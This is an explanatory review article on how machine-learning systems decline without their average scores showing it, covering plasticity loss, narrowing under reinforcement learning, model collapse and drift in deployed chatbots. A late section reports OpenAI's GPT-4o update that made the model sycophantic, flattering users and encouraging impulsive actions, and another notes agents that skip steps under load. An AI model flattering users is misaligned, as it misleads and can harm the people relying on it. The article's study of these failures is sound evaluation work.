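More recent studies disagree about when the loss occurs, partly because they use different settings. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found it late in training, when large, densely connected networks developed more dormant units and their gradients shrank. Networks of the same size with many connections removed largely avoided this.

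By contrast, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found the greatest loss early in training. They trained agents on three simulated movement tasks and added random noise to the agents' sensors or actions. To measure plasticity, they shifted each of the network's current predictions by a random amount and trained it towards the shifted values for a fixed number of steps:

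plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before

If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. The new targets always start at about the same distance from the predictions, so results from different points in training are comparable.

Noise accelerated the loss of plasticity on harder tasks but helped preserve it on easier ones. Periodically resetting the network to fresh random weights improved results on the two harder tasks, and the benefit grew as sensor noise increased. In the hardest settings, though, the main failure was that the network's estimates of future reward grew out of control, rather than plasticity loss. Such divergence can itself cause severe plasticity loss, so a low plasticity score may be a symptom of another fault.

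The speed of change in the task may matter too. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when tasks change gradually, and says that existing research assumes abrupt changes. This claim overlooks an experiment by Dohare and colleagues in which the inputs changed slowly, one bit at a time. Error still rose with all six types of unit tested. This suggests that gradual change doesn't always prevent the loss, although the networks had only five hidden units and the result may not carry over to larger ones.

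*SingularClip* describes three causes of deterioration: dormant units, growing weights, and outdated optimizer averages. Optimizers such as Adam use running averages of past gradients to set the size and direction of each step. After a change of task, those averages still reflect the previous task.

In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) propose another mechanism for robots trained with PPO. The policy chooses each movement at random from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and σ can shrink too early in training. They prove that, under certain conditions, the gradient then grows at least in proportion to 1/σ and the sharpest curvature of the training objective in proportion to 1/σ². Plain gradient descent is generally stable only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by that curvature. If σ falls from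 1 to 0.1, the largest safe learning rate is about 100 times smaller, so a rate that worked at the start may wreck the policy. Their experiments suggest that some existing remedies work partly by affecting σ.

### Longer pretraining and harder fine-tuning

Developers of language models face a similar problem. They pretrain a model on a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions with good answers. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that is better after pretraining is also better after fine-tuning. The study used OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, whose developers had published copies saved at many points during pretraining.

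Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pretraining always did better. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of responses to instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it did no better than a copy with half as much pretraining. The differences are small, but a developer who relied on the scores before fine-tuning would have paid for 30% more pretraining and ended up with a worse product.

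All the copies came from a single training run whose learning rate fell over time, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of pretraining. Springer and colleagues removed this confound by training new models of 15 million to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. Each model's learning rate followed its own schedule and reached zero at the end of training.

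The researchers then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, and beyond a certain point the added damage outweighed the benefit of the extra training. Noise has no content that could conflict with what a model has learned, so the result suggests that longer pretraining makes models more fragile in general. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. When the researchers chose the best learning rate for each model, very long pretraining still led to worse results on the new task for two of six datasets, and worse predictions of general text for four.

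They explain the effect with a simplified network that learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength s reduces the error by s², but noise in the weights then adds an error of c · s, where c depends on the size of the network and the amount of noise:

change in error after noise = c · s − s² = s(c − s)

If c is 1, a feature of strength 3 lowers the error by 6, while one of strength 0.5 raises it by 0.25. The noiseless model improves with every feature, but the noisy one gets worse once the remaining features are weaker than c.

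This fragility differs from the loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues measured. A fragile model may still learn the new task but lose more of what it knew before. It isn't clear how far the effect extends to larger models. OLMo-1B got worse beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. Springer and colleagues found no decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per parameter. If the decline begins at the same ratio in both models, the larger one would need about 17 trillion tokens to show it, but nobody has established that the ratio determines when the decline begins.

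### Identical pictures from different networks

Two networks can also arrive at identical outputs by different routes, without either having deteriorated. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studied pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small neural network generates each image by taking the position of a pixel and returning its colour. For a picture of a skull, the researchers started a second network of equivalent design with random weights and trained it by ordinary gradient descent to reproduce the picture.

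The two skulls look the same. Each picture shows a network's output for every pixel, so no test on those pixels could distinguish the networks. But their hidden units are very different. Each unit's response to every pixel also forms a picture. In the bred network, these pictures are mostly symmetrical, with distinct units for features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, they are a disorderly patchwork, and only the final output is symmetrical.

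Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, some changes adjusted the mouth or made the skull wink, while changes to the trained network distorted the picture in meaningless ways. The researchers say the trained network has a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles a single concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent interfere with one another. They suspect that large models have the same flaw and that it limits how well those models generalize and learn.

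The evidence for this is thin. The detailed comparisons cover three pictures, and the two kinds of network differ in much more than the training algorithm, since people guided the breeding over many generations. Changing a weight also isn't the same as learning, so the experiment doesn't show that the bred network would learn a new picture faster.

For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mainly on odd patterns of error as evidence. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three trials out of three, but got a similar sum about chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They say its internals may have become better organised, or it may have had enough training examples to hide the same flaw. If both right and wrong answers are compatible with the hypothesis, testing it requires looking inside the model.

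Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tested this more directly by changing how a network organises its internals. They trained a second network to compress the first one's activations and penalised the first when its activations were hard to compress. For a picture of a butterfly, the penalty made the hidden units much more regular and left the image almost unchanged.

They then tried the penalty on a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. It had to learn division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic that wraps around after 96. The ordinary transformer answered 99% of its training problems correctly in under 1,000 steps, but in a typical run it took about 79,000 to reach 99% on problems it hadn't seen. With the penalty, it needed about a twelfth as many steps, based on the median of eight runs. This shows that changing a network's internals can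 greatly speed up learning, at least for a small network and one kind of arithmetic. The comparison counts only the transformer's training steps, not the work of training the second network. The effect on large language models is still unknown.

### When is an internal change dangerous?

The same experiment shows that a hidden change can be an improvement. For tens of thousands of steps, the transformer's accuracy on new problems stayed near zero while regular patterns slowly formed inside it. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. Sheppard and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the number of dimensions a network's activations occupy fell sharply around the time grokking began. An alarm triggered by falling dimensionality could therefore go off just as a network learns the general rule.

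Rank was also an unreliable guide to plasticity in Dohare and colleagues' experiment with scrambled images of handwritten digits. Shrink and Perturb, a method that keeps weights small and adds a little noise to them, almost eliminated the loss of plasticity, yet its effective rank was lower than that of ordinary training, which lost plasticity steadily. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training, lost more plasticity than ordinary training, even though its dormant units, weights and rank were similar. Gradients are no more consistent, since they shrank in the large reinforcement-learning networks but grow without limit in Grieco and colleagues' analysis.

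*AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) concludes that the precise cause of plasticity loss is unknown. It cites earlier work showing that, for any proposed warning sign, researchers can construct a case in which its correlation with plasticity loss disappears or reverses. The paper's method avoids the question by periodically resetting the whole network. A reset normally causes a temporary drop in performance, which could be dangerous in a real robot, so the method uses two networks. While one acts, the other learns from the recorded experience, and it takes over when the first is reset.

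In one comparison, an ordinary agent's average return rose from 171 to 255 between 300,000 and 500,000 steps. A developer looking only at that curve would see steady progress. Over the same period, an agent that used two networks with alternating resets went from 313 to 386. Halving the size of each network, so that together they had as many parameters as the ordinary agent's, made almost no difference, so extra capacity doesn't explain the advantage. But Maheshwari and colleagues use performance as a proxy for plasticity, so they can't show that restored plasticity accounts for the whole gain.

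Training a copy of the network on something new is a more direct test than counting dormant units. Moalla and colleagues used a version of this test, as did Bordne and Biedenkapp. However, *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* notes that a network may keep its ability to fit new training data but lose its ability to generalize from them, which a test that measures only training error would miss.

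Whether lost plasticity does harm also depends on whether the network is trained again. Dohare and colleagues point out that developers freeze a language model's weights before releasing it, so the model can't lose plasticity while people use it. The risk arises when developers need to correct or update it. Extra fragility could then make safety training less effective or cause that training to damage other abilities, but this is a conjecture. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B on a dataset meant to make models helpful and harmless. They then measured its general abilities and how well it followed instructions, but not whether it had become less harmful.

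## How can a model's range of outputs shrink while its average score rises?

Lost plasticity stays hidden until someone trains the network again. A loss of variety is visible in the outputs, but a developer who collects one answer per question and averages the scores will still miss it, and the average may go up.

### When pass@1 rises and pass@100 falls

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. After further training, it solves 50 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 50. Its pass@1 has risen from 10% to 45%, but its pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, has fallen for large k.

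| Attempts per problem (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 4 | 34% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 50% |

The older model overtakes the newer one at the seventh attempt. The newer model is better for someone who needs a single answer and can't check it, but the older model is better for someone who can make ten attempts and check each one. For the half of the problems that the newer model can no longer solve, the chance of a correct answer on each attempt has fallen from 10% to zero.

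### Why reward-driven training narrows a model's choices

Entropy measures how spread out a model's choices are:

H = −Σ p · ln p

A model that uses four methods equally often has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39, and one that always uses the same method has an entropy of 0. For language models, researchers usually calculate entropy over the possible next tokens and average it over all the positions in an answer.

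Developers often train models on mathematics or code with a reward of 1 if an automatic check accepts the final answer and 0 if it doesn't. A model that always uses one correct method earns the maximum, so it gains nothing by keeping a second. Training also favours whichever correct method is already more common. If a model uses method A in 9% of attempts and method B in 1%, and fails in the rest, training reinforces A nine times as often as B, even though both earn a reward of 1. A language model's probabilities depend exponentially on its internal scores, so if A's score rises by 2.7 and B's by 0.3, the ratio of their probabilities grows from 9:1 to about 99:1.

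Rare solutions also get less training signal. A widely used algorithm called GRPO samples a group of attempts at each problem and compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. All eight attempts fail 43% of the time on a problem with a 10% success rate, and 92% of the time on one with a 1% success rate.

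In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO and traced most of the fall in entropy to tokens in the rewarded answers. *UloRL* (2025) attributes falling entropy more narrowly to rewarded tokens to which the model already assigned very high probability. In its experiments, entropy rose when those tokens were left out of training.

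As entropy fell in Jin and colleagues' experiments, answers became less varied and the model became overconfident. It gave higher probabilities to both its right and wrong answers, and the gap between the two narrowed. But scores could improve without this loss of entropy. In one run, the researchers added a bonus for entropy whenever it dropped below its starting level. Entropy stayed near that level, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition problems, ended higher than without the bonus. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the bonus has to adapt during training because a fixed one isn't enough to keep entropy from collapsing.

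### Base models that catch up at large k

The worked example exaggerates a pattern that Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models trained by reinforcement learning with the base models from which they were trained. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six benchmarks. They also tested models for coding and for mathematics problems with images. Each model made up to 128 or 1,024 attempts at every problem, depending on the benchmark.

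The trained models scored higher when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

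Yue and colleagues also followed one model through training and tested it on 821 competition problems that it hadn't trained on.

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 rose mostly in the first 150 steps, while most of the drop in pass@256 came later. The last 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points, so a developer who watched only pass@1 would have had no reason to stop training.

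Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. Making the trained model's word choices more random, to match the base model's entropy, improved its pass@k slightly but left it below the base model's. Extra randomness can't easily bring back a solution that training has made extremely unlikely.

### Do correct answers show correct reasoning?

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that base models' pass@k scores include correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. They counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was correct and an 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning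 stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. On two easier benchmarks the advantage was less clear, and on Minerva there was none.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is the weak point. They had it check each solution several times and inspected some of its verdicts by hand, but a judge that misread untidy solutions would still favour the trained model. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about guessing and read solutions to the hardest problems themselves. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could assess, and the trained model to four. The sample is tiny, but they found the same crossover in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing therefore probably inflates the base models' lead on some mathematics benchmarks but does not explain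 the whole pattern.

### When training adds abilities

Other experiments found real expansion, mostly with different training problems or a richer training signal. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled everything their small models had seen. They pretrained the models on artificial word problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty. On problems within the original range, pass@1 rose but pass@128 didn't, partly because it was already near its maximum. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42%. Training on much harder problems didn't help. A solution counted as correct only if every reasoning step was correct, so lucky guesses can't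 explain the gains.

Partial credit can help when a model never succeeds. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote a family of programming puzzles in an invented language. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and training with a pass-or-fail reward didn't help. The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of test cases its programs passed, until it occasionally solved a whole puzzle. After they switched to the pass-or-fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before climbing to nearly 100%. To a user, that rise is a new ability, but the experiment can't prove that training created it from nothing, because by the rule of three the original model's average success rate could have been as high as about 0.02%.

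Worked examples can have a similar effect. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply four text transformations in a row. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%. After supervised training on composed examples, accuracy was 40–48%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 50–61% with half as much training data. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning greatly improved models' ability to combine known transformations.

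Cai and colleagues had each model attempt every problem 256 times to find problems at the edge of its ability. They gave the model a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these problems, then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 had risen by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three benchmarks, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the teacher from the effect of the choice of problems.

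The average of −0.5 combines large increases and large decreases. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, ordinary training raised pass@1 from 9.2% to 12.4% while pass@256 fell from 73.6% to 55.4%. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 12.2% to 36.7%. On all three benchmarks, Llama's range shrank and Qwen3-8B's grew, so the result depends heavily on the starting model.

### Agents that gain range and lose precision

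Agents can use what they learn from one action to choose the next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the base model solved 77 at least once in 64 attempts and the trained model solved 81. The trained model's lead widened with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues saw. However, the trained model solved only five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time.

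The evidence that the training method matters is stronger. A copy trained to imitate expert solutions to the same training problems solved only 73 of the questions. The reinforcement-learning model solved nine questions that this copy missed, and missed one that the copy solved. Imitation doesn't always narrow a model, though. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's long written reasoning raised pass@k at every k they tested.

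Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* that trained agents can keep their lead as the number of attempts, k, grows, but they found a different kind of narrowing. On a coding task, a trained 4-billion-parameter agent solved 59.0% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 48.3% for its base model. With only a quarter of the usual turns, the trained agent did worse than the base model, solving 29.2% compared with 34.0%.

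The agent had become better at recovering from mistakes, which uses up turns. During training, its reward for finishing the task rose by 0.331 while the average quality of its individual steps fell by 0.097. Placed in the same situation as the base model, it chose the better next step slightly less than half the time, but after a deliberately inserted mistake it did so 67% of the time. An agent like this is a poor choice for payments or database changes, where a mistake may be impossible to undo. Randomly varying the turn limit during training largely solved the problem, raising the score with a quarter of the turns to 38.1% without lowering the score at the full limit.

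Pass-or-fail training on problems that a model already solves occasionally seems mainly to make its successes more frequent, though sometimes the rare ones become rarer. Training is more likely to expand the model's range when the problems are slightly too hard for it, or when it gets partial credit, examples or feedback from its environment. Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and none of those described here used more than 32 billion, so they are weak evidence about the much longer training runs at leading companies.

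### How rare cases disappear in model collapse

Narrowing can build up when models are trained on the outputs of earlier models. Developers do this deliberately when real data are scarce, and accidentally when they collect text from the web, which now contains a lot of machine-written material. Over several generations, this can lead to model collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) credits Shumailov and colleagues (2024) with finding that such training erodes the tails of the data and reduces its diversity. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), they described a process in which the model gets worse with each round of training until it is useless.

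Rare cases disappear first, even if every model learns its training data perfectly:

1. A collection of 1,000 human-written documents includes one about a rare disease.
2. A model learns the share of each topic exactly and writes 1,000 new documents. On average one is about the disease, but there is a 37% chance that none is.
3. If none is, a second model trained only on the new documents never encounters the disease and never writes about it, so the topic can't return.
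4. If the topic survives, it faces a similar risk in the next generation.

| Topic's original share | Chance it is gone after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1% | Below 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 73% | 84% |

Real models have more sources of error than this example. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three that build up over the generations: the limited sample, as in this example, the network's inability to represent the data exactly, and the training procedure's failure to find the best fit. Any error that makes outputs slightly more typical reduces the extremes most, proportionally. If the standard deviation of a bell curve shrinks by 10%, the share of cases more than three original standard deviations from the mean falls by about two thirds, from 0.27% to 0.09%.

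The early losses barely change the overall score. Suppose ten rare topics each make up 0.1% of the test questions, and the model answers 90% of all questions correctly. After one generation, about four of the ten topics have disappeared. Even if the model now fails every question about them, its score drops by only about a third of a percentage point, which is less than the standard error of nearly one point on a 1,000-question test. If the developer draws the test from the new documents, it won't include any questions about the lost topics, and the score won't drop at all.

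The definition of collapse can also hide this stage. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) defines collapse as a decline in performance on held-out data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* counts a model as collapsed only if its expected error is much higher than it would be with the same amount of natural data. Both definitions use averages, so a model could lose many rare topics before meeting either one.

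### Keeping the original data

In the example, each generation's documents replace the previous ones. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared replacement with accumulation, in which developers keep the original data and add synthetic data to it. *SynthSentry* (2026) credits them with showing that accumulation "breaks the curse of recursion".

A calculation shows why it helps. Take the random error that one generation of 1,000 documents adds to a topic's share, measured as a variance, and call it 1. Under replacement, each generation adds its full error to the last. Under accumulation, the first synthetic batch is half of the collection, the second is a third, and so on, and their errors shrink with the square of those fractions:

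- Replacement: 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which reaches 10 after ten generations
- Accumulation: 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which never exceeds 0.65

The original document about the rare disease also stays in the collection, so the topic can't vanish from the training data.

Accumulation protects less well against systematic errors. Suppose the disease appears half as often in each model's output as in its training data. After ten generations, the topic's share falls to about 0.1% of its original level under replacement and 34% under accumulation. The share keeps falling under accumulation because real documents make up less and less of the collection. If fresh real data instead made up half of every training set, the share would level off at two thirds of its original level.

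*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites work from 2025 showing that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, and earlier work showing that the quality of the first model and the proportion of real data also matter. Collapse also doesn't always narrow a model's range of outputs. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), with only 10% real data in each round, errors built up and the model's outputs gradually spread out.

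Developers can also check synthetic data before using it. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* describes a process that targets the current model's weaknesses with new examples, uses a strong labeller to supply verified answers, and adds the new examples to all the earlier data. Each new model is trained from the same base model rather than from its predecessor's weights. *SynthSentry* argues that remedies like these assume a developer who controls the training loop, knows which model produced the data, or has reliable labels. Someone who collects text from the web may have none of these.

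### Measures that reveal the loss

| Measure | Loss it can reveal | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| pass@k up to large k | Problems the model no longer solves | Lucky guesses |
| Entropy | Choices narrowing during training | Variety among wrong answers |
| Coverage of rare categories | Topics or methods missing from the outputs | Categories nobody listed |
| Error on rare cases | Worse answers to unusual inputs | Too few rare cases in the test |

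Of these measures, entropy takes the least computation to track, because training already produces the probabilities it needs, but it is only a rough guide. Across Jin and colleagues' training runs, entropy correlated positively with pass@64 on Minerva (0.57) but negatively with pass@64 on an instruction-following test (−0.32).

Measuring coverage takes more outputs than measuring an average score. By the rule of three, if a healthy model writes about a topic in 0.1% of its documents, the topic's absence from a sample of 3,000 is a warning that the model may have lost it. To measure error on rare cases, an evaluator can give every topic the same number of questions. In the example with ten rare topics, the four lost ones would then score zero, regardless of the overall average.

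Like accuracy, pass@k shows only the net change. Cai and colleagues report that their method reduced the number of unsolved problems across the five models from 538 to 350, and that 226 of the original 538 became solvable. That leaves 312 of the original problems among the 350 still unsolved, so the models must have stopped solving 38 others. Comparing the lists of solved problems before and after training would identify them.

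## Why does decline in a deployed system escape its average scores?

A company that runs a model for the public keeps changing the servers, software and instructions around it, and any of these changes can make the model's answers worse, even without further training. Drift is a change over time in a deployed system's behaviour or in the cases it handles. It can continue for weeks before it appears in the company's average scores.

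### How averages over time and traffic dilute a fault

Suppose a company tracks an AI system's average accuracy over the past 12 months, with the same number of requests each month. Accuracy holds at 95% for a year, then falls to 83% the next month. Because that month is only one-twelfth of the average, the 12-point fall lowers the average by 1 point. If the company's alarm goes off when the average drops 3 points, accuracy has to stay at 83% for three months to trigger it.

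Averaging over traffic works in the same way as averaging over slices of a benchmark. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests and raises their error rate from 5% to 55%:

rise in overall error rate = 0.008 × (55% − 5%) = 0.4 points

On a 1,000-question test, a 5% error rate has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a rise of 0.4 points would probably go unnoticed. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 48,000 questions before the fault and another 48,000 after. But if the evaluator sent 20 questions directly to the faulty servers, about 11 answers would be wrong instead of 1.

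Companies' public figures have the same weakness. According to OpenAI's incident page *Elevated error rates for GPT 5.5 in Codex*, the company's availability figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, so individual customers' availability may differ.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

The 0.8% comes from a real incident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and also offers it through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, so a fault can affect only some users.

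On 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4, initially 0.8%, began going to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load sent more requests to those servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

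The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user who reached the wrong server would probably reach it again with follow-up messages. Suppose 1,000 users send 100 requests each, and 0.8% of all requests go to the wrong server. If the routing is random, about 550 users have at least one misrouted request, and most of them have only one or two. If it is completely sticky, eight users have all 100 of their requests misrouted. The overall share is the same, but in the sticky case those eight users find the product consistently bad while the other 992 never encounter the problem.

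Updates on 25 and 26 August introduced two more faults. One occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The other affected the fast approximate method Anthropic used to find the most probable next tokens. A bug in the compiler, which translates code for the chip, sometimes made this method drop the most probable token. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had been masking the bug, but Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem.

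Claude Opus 4.1 gave lower-quality responses for 56.5 hours, according to the programmer Simon Willison in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. That is 7.6% of August, so even a 10-point drop in accuracy during those hours would have lowered the monthly average by less than 0.8 points.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests missed the faults. The evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen problems. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

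Noise can explain why tests missed the problem in the early weeks, but probably not why they missed it in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted. Anthropic doesn't report how much worse the misrouted answers were, but at the error rates assumed above, they would raise the overall error rate by 8 percentage points. A 1,000-question test would easily detect that increase if its questions were routed like users' requests, but a test of any size would miss it if run only on correctly configured servers. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, which should catch such routing errors.

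### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode in March and April 2026. This time, three changes to Claude Code and related products caused the problems, and the models themselves were unaffected.

| Change | In effect | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
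| Old reasoning cleared when a user returned after more than an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept clearing it on every later turn |
| New instruction to keep text short | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

Two of the changes overlapped between 26 March and 7 April, and none was in effect between 10 and 16 April. A user could therefore have seen Claude Code get worse, recover and get worse again, while a colleague who never left a session idle had a different experience. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

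Averaging does not explain every case. Anthropic had found in tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits, and it considered this a good trade until users objected. The clearing bug escaped detection because it affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company.

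The instruction to keep text short limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing showed no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions to see what each line did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A combined score could easily have hidden this, since a 3% drop in one of ten equally weighted evaluations lowers the average by only 0.3% if the other nine stay the same.

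### The GPT-4o update and missing measurements

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. No breakdown of OpenAI's test results would have solved this problem. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

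The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version while others keep the old one. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the user data and later called this the wrong decision.

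A larger A/B test would have measured more precisely how much users liked the model, but people may like being flattered. Separate results for each user group might have been just as misleading for the same reason. OpenAI needed a test of sycophancy and has since added one to its release process.

An evaluator who discovers a decline can check whether any breakdown of the existing results would have revealed it. If so, averaging hid the decline, and the evaluator can use a shorter time window or score each server or user group separately. If not, nobody measured what changed, and the evaluator needs a new test. Claude's routing fault probably involved both problems, since a breakdown by server would have isolated it, but only if Anthropic had been scoring the quality of live answers.

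*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) lists seven ways in which agents fail in continuous use, several of which produce no error message. For example, when a customer database is slow, an agent may receive an outdated profile in the correct format and act on it confidently. Under heavy load, a system may skip steps to meet its time limit, so its response times look fine while its decisions get worse. An agent's later steps can also look consistent with one another because they all build on the same early mistake.

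Pandey simulated a recommendation system whose outputs narrowed from 20 categories to 3 over five weeks. The simulation held accuracy almost constant by design, so it can't show how often accuracy misses such narrowing in practice. But it does expose a flaw in one of Pandey's measures. The published entropy figures match a calculation that divides by the maximum entropy for the categories still in use, not for the original 20.

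| Week | Categories | Accuracy | Entropy as published | Entropy relative to 20 categories (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 88% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 20 | 87% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 8 | 87% | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 8 | 86% | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 3 | 86% | 0.87 | 0.32 |

By week 4, the system has lost 12 of its 20 categories, but the published entropy has returned to its starting level. Comparing the system to a fixed reference point makes the loss obvious.

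### Control charts and cumulative sums

The simplest fixed reference for a deployed model is a set of questions that an evaluator asks every day under the same conditions. Scores still vary by chance, so the evaluator needs a rule for deciding when a low score indicates a real decline. Factories have long used control charts for this kind of decision. The basic version, the Shewhart chart, signals an alarm when a single result is more than three standard deviations from its normal level.

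A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls instead:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + (normal score − score on day t) / σ − 0.5)

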